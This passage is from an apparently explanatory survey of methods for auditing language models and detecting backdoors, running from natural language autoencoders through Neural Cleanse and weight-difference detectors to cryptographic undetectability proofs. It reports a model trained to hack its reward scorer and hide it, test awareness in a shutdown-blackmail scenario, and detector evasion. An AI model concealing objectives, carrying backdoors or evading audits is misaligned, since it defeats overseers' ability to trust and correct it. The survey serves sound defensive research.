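where $h$ is the list of activations, $z$ is the description and $\text{AR}$ is the second copy. As in a sparse autoencoder, the aim is to compress and rebuild the activations, but here the compressed form is a few short paragraphs of English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, report that the reconstructions captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations. The rest never got into the descriptions.

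Anthropic used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it. An early version of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case it answered in Russian, and the descriptions showed that it had represented the user as a Russian speaker long before it wrote any Russian. The team then suspected the training data, where they found prompts translated into English but paired with answers still in the original language.

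The team also looked for signs that the model recognised tests as tests. In one scenario, the model learns that an engineer who plans to shut it down is having an affair, and the test is whether it will resort to blackmail. It didn't, and its written reasoning in the example given never mentioned a test. But the descriptions of its activations included the phrase "this is a safety evaluation context". The team sampled 50 random points from each transcript and flagged the transcript if any description showed such awareness. They flagged more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned being tested. They also flagged two of 50 real coding sessions used for comparison, and both turned out to be conversations about designing evaluations.

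The training does not require the descriptions to be true, so the team checked them. They paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their order and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, which suggests that the two copies had not developed a private code. The team also tested whether the descriptions relate to what the model does next. When Opus 4.6 wrote a rhyming couplet, the description at the end of the first line mentioned "rabbit" as the coming rhyme. The team changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, converted both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's activations. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time.

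To check the method's measure of test awareness, the researchers varied how realistic the prompts were and pushed the model's activations towards or away from the idea of being tested. The measured awareness generally moved in the expected direction. This supports using the method to compare one test with another, but a measured rate of 20% doesn't mean the model was 20% sure it was in a test.

The descriptions also contain many false statements about the text the model is reading. For example, they may name a book that fits the subject but that the text never mentions. General themes are more reliable than details, and a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs at several points in the text. An auditor can check a claim about the text against the text itself, but has no such check for a claim about what the model suspects.

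The test most relevant to hidden failures used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit flaws in the program that scored its answers, and to conceal that it was doing so. AI agents had to find out why the model behaved oddly. Some agents with a natural language autoencoder succeeded without seeing any of the model's training data. Sparse autoencoders trained on the same general text didn't reliably help, because they had features for individual oddities, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the motive behind them.

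That success depended on reading the right layer, since descriptions from a later layer didn't mention the motive. The method is also slow. It writes about 500 tokens for each point it examines, so covering every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens is impractical. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also worry that a backdoored model may be unable to describe its trigger in words, even if other tools can detect the trigger in the activations.

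### Training a network to be readable

Researchers can also try to make the network simpler, much as Rudin recommends for high-stakes decisions. In November 2025 OpenAI described language models it had trained with nearly all their weights fixed at zero, so that each neuron connects to only a few others. On simple tasks, such as closing a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, the researchers could trace the calculation from input to output. The parts of the network needed for a task were about 16 times smaller than in an ordinary model that performed equally well.

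These readable networks needed roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability, so they are tiny by current standards. Nobody has shown that a leading model could work this way.

### Naming most parts and ruling out one behaviour

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, responded to Goodfire's papers by recalling why researchers wanted to read networks in the first place. They hoped to explain unexpected harmful behaviour and perhaps to anticipate it. A description that fits most of a neuron's activations on ordinary text may be of little use for that purpose.

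Qwen3-32B has 64 layers with 25,600 of these neurons in each, which makes about 3.3 million poles at two per neuron. If 2% to 4% of the poles are not yet understood, that is 66,000 to 131,000 poles. The Lazarus attack on a smaller model needed only seven neurons, and Microsoft's researchers deliberately chose ones that are almost inactive in ordinary use. Describing neurons by the ordinary text that activates them most strongly reveals least about neurons like these.

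Labeled neurons could also be involved in a backdoor. Tigges and colleagues describe one that responds to Colorado and, in a rare second role, to tornadoes. They found the second role because ordinary text mentions tornadoes, but it would not contain a secret trigger phrase.

A backdoor could consist entirely of neurons whose functions are correctly labeled. Suppose one neuron detects dates, another detects the year 2027, and a third makes commands that download files more likely. Each could be useful in a model without a backdoor. The harm would come from a connection that makes the third neuron fire when the first two do, and a list of what each neuron does wouldn't include that connection. To rule out the backdoor, an inspector would have to show that the date can't trigger the command on any input.

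## Can a backdoor be found before it is triggered?

Auditors can sometimes find a backdoor without knowing its trigger. They do best when they can compare the suspect model with a trusted, unmodified version of it. Without one, current detectors miss some backdoors and can raise many false alarms. Almost all the evidence comes from backdoors that researchers planted, which may be easier to find than an attacker's.

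### What an auditor may have to work with

Some auditors can only send a model inputs and read its outputs, for example when a company sells access to the model but keeps its weights private. To find a backdoor, they have to guess an input that contains the trigger. If the trigger is three tokens long and the model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 125 trillion possible triggers.

A developer who trained a model on other people's data can search that data for poisoned examples. People who download a model usually can't, because developers often release the weights but keep the full training data private, as *Watch the Weights* (2025) points out. But these users have white-box access, meaning they can read the weights and activations as well as the outputs. This lets them calculate which changes to an input would affect the output most and look for odd patterns in the weights.

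A reference model narrows the search further. If somebody added a backdoor to a copy of a public model, the backdoor must lie in the differences between the copy and the original. Comparing the two won't reveal a backdoor that was already in the original.

### Searching for the smallest trigger

Neural Cleanse, which Wang and colleagues published in 2019, looks for triggers in image classifiers. It needs white-box access and some correctly labelled clean pictures, but no reference model.

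Making a clean digit classifier classify every picture as a seven requires a large change to the pictures, because the same change has to work on zeros, ones and all the other digits. If a backdoor makes the network output "seven" whenever a small white square appears in the corner, adding that square is enough. The smallest change that works for the class the attacker chose is therefore no larger than the trigger, which attackers usually want to keep small.

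For each class $t$, the program looks for a pattern $\Delta$ and a mask $m$. The mask has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel. At 0 the pixel keeps its original brightness $x_{ij}$, and at 1 the pattern replaces it:

$$x'_{ij} = (1-m_{ij})\,x_{ij} + m_{ij}\,\Delta_{ij}$$

The program adjusts the pattern and the mask to minimise, over the clean pictures,

$$\ell\big(t,\, f(x')\big) + \lambda \sum_{i,j} m_{ij}$$

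Here $f(x')$ is the network's output for the changed picture, and the loss $\ell$ is small when that output is class $t$. The second term is the size of the change. The program adjusts $\lambda$ as it runs, so the change stays small but still works on more than 99% of the clean pictures.

After repeating this for every class, the program checks whether one class needs an unusually small change. If $s_t$ is the size for class $t$, then

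$$\text{anomaly index} = \frac{|s_t - \text{median}|}{1.4826 \times \text{MAD}}$$

MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance of the sizes from their median. The factor 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation if the sizes follow a bell curve. The program flags a class if its size is below the median and its index is above 2.

Suppose the sizes for the ten digits are 12, 50, 58, 62, 69, 71, 75, 82, 88 and 95. The median is 70 and the MAD is 12. The class with size 12 has an index of 58 / 17.8, or about 3.3. The next smallest has an index of 1.1, so only the class with size 12 gets a flag.

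Wang's team tested six backdoored networks and their clean versions. The index was above 3 for every backdoored network and below 2 for every clean one. The table compares the planted triggers with the ones the program reconstructed.

| Task | Classes | Size of planted trigger (pixels) | Size of reconstructed trigger | Clean classes wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 10 | 16 | 12 | 0 |
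| German traffic signs | 43 | 16 | 15 | 0 |
| Faces from YouTube | 1,283 | 25 | 23 | 23 |
| Faces of public figures | 65 | 576 | 171 | 0 |
| Faces, square trigger | 2,622 | 3,481 | 311 | 1 |
| Faces, watermark trigger | 2,622 | 3,598 | 574 | 0 |

The 23 wrong flags show that a flag is weaker evidence of a backdoor in a network with many classes. If the sizes followed a bell curve, about 29 of 1,283 clean classes would fall that far below the median by chance. But the clean version of that network had no flagged classes.

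In the first four networks, the reconstructed trigger appeared in the same place as the planted one. In the last two, which other researchers had altered after training, the program found a much smaller trigger in a different part of the picture. The smaller trigger was enough to detect the backdoor but not always enough to remove it. In the network with the square trigger, Wang's team removed the 30% of neurons in a late layer that responded most strongly to the reconstructed trigger. The reconstructed trigger's success rate fell to 10.1%, but the original trigger still worked 87.3% of the time. Retraining on triggered pictures with the correct labels worked better, cutting the original triggers' success rates to below 7% in all six networks.

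Neural Cleanse can miss large triggers because they need a large mask, just as a clean class does. On traffic signs, detection failed when the trigger covered more than about 19% of the image. A person might notice a sticker that big, but perhaps not a faint pattern of the same size.

An attacker can also plant several backdoors with different targets. Small masks then stop being unusual, and on traffic signs the outlier rule became unreliable once more than eight of the 43 classes had a backdoor. If several triggers lead to the same class, the program finds only one at a time. Wang's team planted nine such triggers and had to run detection and repair three times to get every trigger's success rate below 5%.

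The basic search also assumes that the trigger works on every kind of picture. If a trigger affects only stop signs, no small change will make the network put all the other signs in the attacker's class. The auditor can search each pair of classes separately, which worked in a test on digits, but 43 classes would need 1,806 searches instead of 43. The BadNets attack that made a network classify each digit as the next one up would also be a problem for the basic search, because it had no single target class.

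### Looking for poisoned examples in the training data

A developer who still has the training data can use activation clustering. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues tested this method on digits, road signs and film reviews in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018). For the road signs, they reused the BadNets attack, in which pictures of stop signs with a note on them are labelled as speed-limit signs. The trained network classifies both these pictures and real speed-limit signs as speed limits, but for different reasons, so its activations should differ between the two groups.

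The method runs all the training examples through the network and records the activations in its last hidden layer. It compresses these activations to a few numbers per example, then splits each class into two groups of similar examples. In the team's experiments, more than 99% of the poisoned examples ended up in a different group from the legitimate ones.

The program always produces two groups, even in a clean class, so the developer has to decide whether the split is a sign of poisoning. Clean classes tended to split into roughly equal halves, while poisoned ones had a smaller group whose size matched the share of poisoned examples. The developer can also look at the pictures in the smaller group, or train a new network without those pictures and see how it classifies them. If it classifies most of the pictures labeled "speed limit" as stop signs, they are probably poisoned.

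The method would be hard to apply to a language model's pretraining text, which has no class labels to sort by. The 250 poisoned documents in the experiment made up as little as 0.00016% of the text. A group that small would probably be absorbed into one of the two large groups.

### Getting a language model to reveal its trigger

Neural Cleanse doesn't transfer easily to language models either, which have no short list of classes to check. A word also can't change gradually into another word, as a pixel can from black to white. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) reports that methods that adapted this kind of search to language models recovered only about 16% of the triggers in a public competition. The organisers said this was comparable to sampling sentences at random.

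In 2026, Microsoft researchers published a scanner that uses memorisation to find backdoors. Language models can often reproduce parts of their training data, and these parts may include poisoned examples. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) explain in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* that the scanner gets a model to leak such examples and uses them to recover working triggers. It scores candidate triggers by their effects on the model's outputs and on its attention, the part of the calculation that determines which earlier words influence the next one. The auditor doesn't need to know the trigger or what it does in advance.

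Khilar reports that a method, apparently this scanner, detected 36 of 41 backdoored models (88%) with no false positives. But the scanner works only if the model has memorised the poisoned examples, and Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak signs of memorisation in a backdoored model they had trained. The scanner also seems unsuited to Lazarus, the attack that edits a few neurons in a finished model, because the attacker doesn't train the model on poisoned documents.

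An auditor may not need the exact trigger to find a backdoor. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, planted three kinds of backdoor in two language models with about 7 billion parameters and found that words other than the original trigger also set off the harmful behaviour.

### Comparing a language model with a trusted one

Haselhorst and colleagues published their own detector in September 2026. It starts with a public model that the auditor believes to be clean and trains it to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the clean model learns to imitate the suspect's normal behaviour but not the backdoor. The auditor then runs both models on a larger set of prompts and measures the remaining difference for each prompt $x$:

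$$\text{score}(x) = \sum_l \big\lVert h_l^{\text{clean}}(x) - h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x) \big\rVert$$

Here $h_l(x)$ is the vector of activations in layer $l$ at the last token of the prompt. A second version of the score compares only the directions of the two vectors.

One test backdoor made a model quote the villain Voldemort when a user sounded obsessed with Harry Potter. Ordinary questions about Harry Potter didn't trigger it, but as a group they scored about six standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts. Messages from people obsessed with other fictional worlds scored 2.7 standard deviations above that average. An auditor who saw both groups near the top of the list could guess which prompts to try next.

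The team ranked the same 518 groups of ten prompts for every suspect model. An AI model wrote the prompts without being told about the backdoors, but the team asked it to include a few subjects close to the triggers. Each ranking was scored from 0 to 1, with higher scores when the relevant groups were nearer the top. Across eight backdoored models, the scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.85, while random orderings averaged 0.16 to 0.31. The lowest score was for a model whose trigger was a fixed marker. The team doesn't expect the method to find such arbitrary triggers from ordinary prompts, because the triggers have no related subjects that could point to them.

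These scores measure how well the method ranks prompts, not how often it tells a backdoored model from a clean one. Some group always ranks first, even if the model is clean. The team treats the top 5% of groups as suspicious, about 26 of the 518, so an auditor would have to check many that have nothing to do with a backdoor.

Khilar's detector, from November 2026, can identify part of the trigger without running the suspect model. In one test, Khilar trained a small model to answer questions about capital cities, such as "What is the capital of Peru? I think the answer is Quito." The model normally gave the right answer, Lima, but if the question began with "Quartz ledger:", it gave the user's suggested answer instead.

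To recognise the trigger, the model has to react differently to at least one of its tokens, and this leaves a mark on the weights. The detector subtracts the original model's weights from the suspect's and calculates how strongly the difference, $\Delta W$, would affect each token in the vocabulary. On its own, this is nearly useless, because fine-tuning tends to affect the same tokens whatever the training data. Even two unrelated clean models had token scores with a correlation of 0.78. The detector therefore compares each token's score with its scores in several clean fine-tuned models:

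$$z_k = \frac{\lVert \Delta W\, x_k \rVert - \mu_k}{s_k}$$

Here $x_k$ represents token $k$ as it reaches the layer, and $\mu_k$ and $s_k$ are the mean and standard deviation of that token's scores across the clean models. For the "Quartz ledger:" model, "ledger" scored highest of the 49,152 tokens.

Khilar fixed the procedure in advance and then tested it on 14 ordinary backdoored models built from two small language models. In all 14, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger. A version that decides whether a model has a backdoor flagged none of six clean models, but six is a small sample. By the same calculation as for a perfect test score, a detector that wrongly flags 39% of clean models would still have a 5% chance of flagging none of six.

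The method needs the exact original model and about five clean models fine-tuned from it. It also looks for unusual words, so it may miss triggers such as a combination of two common ones. Other weights besides the ones it examines also make the backdoor work. After Khilar restored all the weights it examines to their original values, the trigger still succeeded 97% of the time.

Researchers can also use sparse autoencoders to look for differences between two models. In May 2026, Kumar trained one on how fine-tuning changed the activations of the small model with the year-triggered backdoor. The autoencoder's best feature was active for 25% of the prompts containing the trigger year and for none of the others. Another type of autoencoder, trained on both models' full activations, had no feature that separated the prompts this well in the main comparison.

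The 25% was the highest score any feature could get. Kumar counted a feature as active on only the top 5% of the 2,500 test prompts, which is 125, and 500 prompts contained the trigger. The way Kumar chose the feature is a more serious limitation than the low score. Kumar picked the best of up to 30,720 features by checking which one matched the triggered prompts, and an auditor who doesn't know the trigger couldn't do that.

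In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap compared individual neurons in fine-tuned models with those in the original models. They used the changes to find neurons behind planted backdoors and other hidden behaviours, and to build auditing methods that start from the weights. They also found that some methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge seem to hide the knowledge with a mechanism that resembles a backdoor, so an auditor could find something that looks like a backdoor in a model that nobody attacked.

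Some detectors become less effective when attackers know how they work. Khilar got one detector to miss both test backdoors by penalising the detector's score during training, and both backdoors still worked every time.

If an auditor finds nothing, the owner can still monitor the model in use. *Watch the Weights* uses the difference between a fine-tuned model's weights and the original's to flag unusual prompts as they arrive. Khilar reports that the method caught 56% to 100% of triggered prompts while flagging at most 1% of normal ones, though it can detect only behaviours that appear in the data used to set it up. Monitoring detects a trigger only after somebody has sent it, but the owner may be able to block the response.

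### Switching off a backdoor without finding its trigger

Another idea is to disable a backdoor without finding it. In *Ghost Hunt* (24 November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried this on 16 backdoored language models with up to 8 billion parameters. They had in mind people who download "abliterated" models, whose weights someone has altered so the models rarely refuse requests. More than 9,000 models on Hugging Face have that word in their names, and all of them differ from their originals, so a backdoor could easily be among the changes.

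The team used steering, which adds a fixed list of numbers, called a direction, to a model's activations while it runs. They took the direction from earlier work by Anthropic, which had used simple questions to build a detector for models that were about to misbehave. Steering in that direction worked no better than steering in random directions. No single setting switched off the backdoors across a whole family of models without damaging the models.

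A direction calculated from the real trigger worked better, but a user who knew the trigger wouldn't have this problem. The experiment doesn't show that Anthropic's detector fails, because a direction in the activations may reveal that a model is about to misbehave without causing the misbehaviour, in which case pushing against it may not help.

### Auditing a model with a hidden objective

In March 2025, Anthropic reported a test of human auditors. One group of researchers trained a language model with a hidden objective of exploiting errors in the programs that score models' answers during training. Four other teams had to find out what was wrong with the model without knowing the objective or how the model had been trained. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective using sparse autoencoders, conversations with the model and searches of the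 data. The fourth team could only talk to the model and did not find the objective.

This suggests that access matters a lot, but only one team had limited access, so differences in skill or luck could also explain the result. The comparison also doesn't show whether the weights or the training data helped more.

A hidden objective is probably easier to find than a backdoor, because it can affect ordinary conversations. Anthropic later tested natural language autoencoders on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had dozens of odd habits, such as asking for tips. An auditor can notice such habits and look for what they have in common, but a well-made backdoor gives no such clues.

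The AI agents that audited that model did better with these autoencoders than with the other tools Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried. Anthropic has also released an open-source copy of the model from the 2025 exercise, so outsiders can try their own methods on it, though they may already know the answer, unlike the four teams in 2025.

*Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* presents a benchmark for detecting backdoors. It covers several ways of planting them, including one meant to evade detection, and specifies what the defender may use. Some techniques could flag poisoned models, but none reliably revealed the backdoor itself. An owner who gets only a warning may have to discard the model without learning whether the warning was right.

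### How many flagged models really have a backdoor?

If backdoors are rare, even a detector that catches most of them can be wrong about nearly every model it flags. For example, an AI agent built a detector for Lazarus for Zeng and colleagues. Without a reference model, it flagged 91.4% of the edited checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) but also 9.7% of the clean ones.

Suppose a website hosts 100,000 checkpoints and somebody has edited one in every 1,000. The detector would flag about 91 of the 100 edited checkpoints. It would also flag 9.7% of the 99,900 clean ones, which is about 9,690. The probability that a flagged checkpoint has been edited is therefore

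$$\frac{0.914 \times 0.001}{0.914 \times 0.001 + 0.097 \times 0.999} \approx 0.0093$$

So less than 1% of the flags would be correct. For half of them to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall roughly a hundredfold, to about 0.09%. Nobody knows the true share of edited checkpoints. If it were one in 100,000, fewer than one flag in 10,000 would be correct at the original false-positive rate.

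The detector would still be useful for deciding which models to examine more closely, since it would cut the list from 100,000 to about 9,800 and keep most of the edited ones. An unflagged model would have about a one in 10,500 chance of having been edited, compared with one in 1,000 before the scan. But somebody would still have to examine thousands of models, and repeating the same scan wouldn't shorten the list, because it would flag the same ones.

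A trusted original can make a backdoor much easier to find. If a checkpoint is supposed to be an exact copy, the user can compare its cryptographic hash with the one the developer published. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and in practice any change to the file produces a different hash. This check would catch every Lazarus edit with essentially no false alarms, as long as the published hash is genuine.

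People often fine-tune models for new tasks or store the weights less precisely to save memory, so many checkpoints are not exact copies. Zeng and colleagues recommend comparing these checkpoints with the original model. Fine-tuning and compression change weights throughout the model, but Lazarus makes large changes to only a few neurons, so seven altered neurons in a layer of more than 12,000 should stand out.

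A backdoor planted by fine-tuning on poisoned data is harder to spot this way, because the fine-tuning also changes weights throughout the model. The auditor then needs a method like Khilar's, which separates the effects of a trigger from those of ordinary fine-tuning. Its false-positive rate is uncertain, so the base-rate problem applies here too.

### Would the same methods find an attacker's backdoor?

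Test models may be unusually easy to examine. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found that fine-tuning a model on a narrow subject changes its activations even when it reads unrelated text. When the researchers measured this change on the first few tokens of random text and added it to the model's activations, the model wrote text that resembled its fine-tuning data. Many test models are trained this narrowly, but an attacker could hide a backdoor among the changes from a long and varied training run.

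Examples containing the trigger also tend to make up a large part of the fine-tuning data in these tests. The trigger appeared in 12.5% of Khilar's training examples, 40% of Kumar's, and about 5% of those that Haselhorst's team used for its own four backdoors. An attacker who controls a model's fine-tuning could choose shares this large, so the tests are realistic for that case. They are much less informative about an attacker who gets 250 documents into a pretraining collection. In that case, there may also be no clean original model for comparison.

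Detection also depends on the size of the model. Khilar's main tests used models with fewer than 500 million parameters, while Haselhorst's team used models with 7 to 9 billion. Khilar also cites a study of detectors for poisoned adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to a model. The detectors' AUC fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on models with 7 billion (0.5 is no better than guessing). The TrojAI programme concluded that weight analysis works much better on smaller models than on large, complex ones.

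Knowing what a backdoor does may not be enough to find its trigger in a realistic model. Qin, Hua and colleagues gave their search methods the harmful behaviour and used them to look for its trigger, such as a prompt giving the year as 2028. The methods worked on simple test backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. An auditor examining an unknown model usually knows neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour.

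No one can directly measure how many real backdoors these methods miss, because there is no collection of confirmed ones to test them on. Researchers could get a better estimate if one group hid backdoors in large models, mixed those models with many clean ones, and didn't tell the people building the detectors which were which. The 2025 exercise worked this way for a single model, but the teams knew from the start that there was something to find.

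## Are there backdoors that no inspection can find?

Cryptographers have proved that, for some kinds of network, a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor that no practical detector can find. In one case, they proved that even a detector with unlimited computing power would fail. All these proofs assume that the trainer builds the backdoor in a particular way. In other cases, a better detector might catch a backdoor that an earlier one missed.

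### Undetectability as a guessing game

Cryptographers define "undetectable" through a game between a model maker and an inspector. The maker secretly tosses a coin, then trains a network honestly if it lands heads and plants a backdoor if it lands tails. The inspector examines the network and guesses which happened. The inspector's advantage is

$$P(\text{answers "backdoored"} \mid \text{backdoored}) - P(\text{answers "backdoored"} \mid \text{honest})$$

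An inspector's advantage is its detection rate minus its false-positive rate. The advantage is 0 for blind guessing, 1 for an inspector that is never wrong, and about 0.82 for the Lazarus detector. A backdoor is undetectable if every inspector the rules allow has an advantage close to 0.

In the black-box game, the inspector can only send inputs to the network and read its outputs. In the white-box game, the inspector also sees all the weights.

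The rules also limit how much computing the inspector can do. Encrypted copies of two different books are computationally indistinguishable, even though somebody who tried every key could tell which was which. With 128-bit keys, a computer testing a billion billion keys a second would need about ten trillion years to try them all. Proofs of this kind cover any "efficient" inspector, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

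Statistical indistinguishability is stronger. Suppose somebody tosses either a fair coin or one that lands heads 51% of the time, and shows you a single toss. Your best guess is right 50.5% of the time, and a faster computer won't improve it, because one toss doesn't contain the information you need. A delivered network is also a single draw, from either the honest process or the dishonest one. If these produce the weights $w$ with probabilities $P(w)$ and $Q(w)$, the total variation distance between them is

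$$d = \tfrac12 \sum_w |P(w) - Q(w)|$$

This is the largest advantage that any inspector can have. For the two coins it is 0.01.

### The loan classifier with a secret key

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays a company called Snoogle to train a loan classifier. The classifier passes the bank's accuracy test on held-out applications. But Snoogle has kept a secret key, which it can use to get any application approved by making a tiny change, perhaps to the last digits of the requested amount. It could sell this service to applicants.

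This backdoor is more flexible than a sticker on a stop sign because the change can differ for each application. The 2022 paper proves two kinds of result about it.

The black-box result uses digital signatures. The holder of a secret signing key can produce a valid signature for any message, and anyone with the matching public key can check it, but nobody without the secret key can feasibly forge one. Snoogle adds a signature check to an ordinary classifier. The check treats the low-order digits of each application as a possible signature on the rest, and overrides the classifier only if the signature is valid. To find an input on which the two classifiers differ, an inspector would have to forge a signature. The proof therefore works for any classifier, as long as one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist. Seeing old triggered applications doesn't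 help anyone make new ones.

The white-box result covers a narrower class of networks, those trained with random Fourier features. These networks have one hidden layer with random weights, and training changes only the output weights. Snoogle uses the bank's data and follows the prescribed algorithm, but takes its random numbers from a different source. These numbers look like ordinary random noise but contain a repeating pattern along one secret direction. Adding that direction to an input reverses every hidden neuron's activation, which reverses the decision.

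An efficient inspector who could spot the pattern could also solve certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe these problems are hard and have built encryption on them. If they are right, no efficient inspector can find the backdoor, even with the weights, the training data and the random numbers. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues give a similar construction for a layer of random neurons that replace negative values with zero. In their proof, they assume that planted cliques are hard to find. A planted clique is like a group of mutual friends hidden in a large random social network.

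The backdoor in Dual EC DRBG, a standardised random-number generator, is a precedent for tampering with random numbers. The full version of *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* mentions it.

The white-box constructions have weaknesses as attacks. Anyone who sees a triggered input alongside the original can subtract one from the other to get the key. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) also reports that in the Fourier construction, people without the key can efficiently find adversarial examples stronger than those the key provides, so this undetectable backdoor may give Snoogle little that an ordinary attacker couldn't get.

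The 2022 paper also rules out one kind of safety certificate. Suppose a training method produced classifiers with no adversarial examples, and a program could efficiently certify this for any such classifier. The program would have to reject the backdoored version, where every input has an adversarial example, so it would detect the backdoor. If the backdoor is undetectable, no such program can exist.

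### Two attempts on modern image classifiers

The white-box proofs rely on weights drawn from a known random distribution, which ordinary trained networks don't have. In May 2026, two groups tried to overcome this limitation.

In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) started with image classifiers that were already trained. They added random noise to some of the weights in the last few layers, along with a faint signal in a secret direction that responds to the trigger. They proved that no efficient inspector can tell the result from a copy with only the noise, assuming that sparse PCA is hard. Sparse PCA here means detecting a slight excess of variation along an unknown direction that involves only a few of the coordinates. They also proved that the noise-only copy gives the same answers as the original classifier if the original's decisions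 are clear-cut enough.

So the theorem doesn't show that the backdoored network is indistinguishable from the original. Anyone with the original's published hash could tell that the weights had changed, though not whether the change was harmless. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, object that normal training doesn't produce such noisy copies, so they are a strange standard for an honest network.

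In experiments on CIFAR-10, Choudhary and colleagues got attack success rates of 93.5% to 99.6%, and accuracy fell by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points. Across all their tests, three published detectors had an average advantage of 0.12. The loss of accuracy seems at odds with the theorem, because if the noisy copies answer like the original, an inspector who knew the original's accuracy could often identify the backdoored copy by testing it. But the proof guarantees only that the inspector's advantage shrinks as the layers get wider, so it may have little bearing on networks of this size.

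Eggen and colleagues trained two common designs, ResNet18 and the Vision Transformer, on photographs and medical images, then changed a single layer in each. The change used a direction that the network already relied on to separate two classes, such as deer and horses, rather than a random one. They conjecture that no practical test can detect the change, and they list the lack of a proof as a limitation. One difficulty in proving it is that the 2022 proof requires the direction to be random and secret, but an inspector can estimate this one.

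In the 16 tests, the backdoored networks put 85% to 100% of triggered pictures in the attacker's class, and Neural Cleanse detected none of the backdoors. But some of the triggers also worked on clean networks. One made a clean Vision Transformer classify 91% of cars as trucks, compared with 95% for the backdoored one. Another made a backdoored network confuse two types of blood cell 89% of the time, compared with 0% for the clean version. The backdoor therefore added 4 percentage points in the first case and 89 in the second.

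### Why unlimited computing power wouldn't help

The backdoor in the July paper by Bogdanov and colleagues is the one that even an inspector with unlimited computing power cannot find. It works in deep networks that meet three conditions. The first layer must compress the input with random weights that training never changes. The later layers must roughly preserve distances, so that they neither merge different signals nor greatly enlarge small differences. The inputs must be whole numbers in a limited range, like pixel brightness values.

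A small example shows how the proof works. Suppose the first layer turns 40 input numbers into two weighted sums. The trainer wants a pattern of +1s and −1s that can be added to any input while leaving both sums almost unchanged. There are about 1.1 trillion possible patterns. A typical one changes each sum by about 6, but if the weights are drawn honestly at random, about 7,000 patterns will change both sums by less than 0.00063 by chance.

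A dishonest trainer picks a pattern first and then draws random weights for which it works. Sets of weights with many working patterns therefore turn up slightly too often:

$$P_{\text{backdoored}}(A) = P_{\text{honest}}(A)\times\frac{N(A)}{\text{average of } N}$$

Here $A$ is the first layer's weights and $N(A)$ is the number of patterns that work for them. An inspector with unlimited time could find a working pattern, but this wouldn't show that the network is backdoored, because honest weights have thousands of them. The best possible strategy is to compute $N(A)$ and answer "backdoored" if it is above average. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that $N(A)$ varies little between honest networks when the layer has far fewer outputs than inputs, so even this strategy barely beats guessing. For a layer with $n$ inputs and $m$ outputs, the advantage over guessing is at most about $\sqrt{m/n}$,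 ignoring constants and logarithms.

This half of the theorem doesn't rely on the assumption that some problems are hard to solve. The claim that the backdoor gives the trainer special power does, because the backdoor is useful only if other people can't find an equally good pattern. A computer could search all the patterns for 40 inputs, but not for several hundred. Under standard assumptions about lattices, no efficient algorithm can find a pattern nearly as good as the trainer's.

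Unlike Snoogle's, this backdoor makes two different inputs produce nearly the same output and doesn't let the trainer choose a label. That may be harmless in a classifier, since a picture should usually keep its label when each pixel changes by one brightness step. It matters more in a system that has to tell inputs apart, such as one that matches faces. The team also suggests a benign use: a developer could reveal the pattern to prove who trained the model.

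Their demonstration on small pictures of clothing compressed 784 pixels to 256 sums. For those sizes, $\sqrt{m/n}$ is 0.57, so the theorem guarantees very little. Reducing that value to 0.01 would take 10,000 times as many inputs as sums. In another test, with 100 inputs and 10 sums, the planted pattern changed the sums by about $10^{-10}$, while the best pattern that three search algorithms found changed them by 0.03. But at that size, weights without a backdoor would almost certainly contain no pattern with so small an effect, so an inspector with unlimited computing power would detect the backdoor. The team thinks efficient inspectors probably still couldn't, but hasn't proved this.

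### Does this mean interpretability can't help?

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues write that, under standard assumptions, "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible". This is right in the sense that no efficient method can detect every backdoor. Interpretability methods are calculations on weights and activations, so the white-box theorems apply to them as much as to any other detector. But the theorems cover only some constructions:

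| Construction | Networks covered | Inspectors it defeats | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, signatures | Any classifier | Efficient, outputs only | Proved if one-way functions exist |
| Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, random features | One hidden layer of random weights | Efficient, with the weights | Proved if lattice or clique problems are hard |
| Choudhary and colleagues | Trained image classifiers, compared with noisy copies | Efficient, with the weights | Proved if sparse PCA is hard |
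| Eggen and colleagues | ResNet18 and Vision Transformer | Practical tests, with the weights | Conjectured |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks with a fixed random first layer | All | Proved |

Interpretability might find the signature backdoor. The inspector can't trigger it, but the weights contain the signature check, and Eggen and colleagues say white-box inspection would easily discover it.

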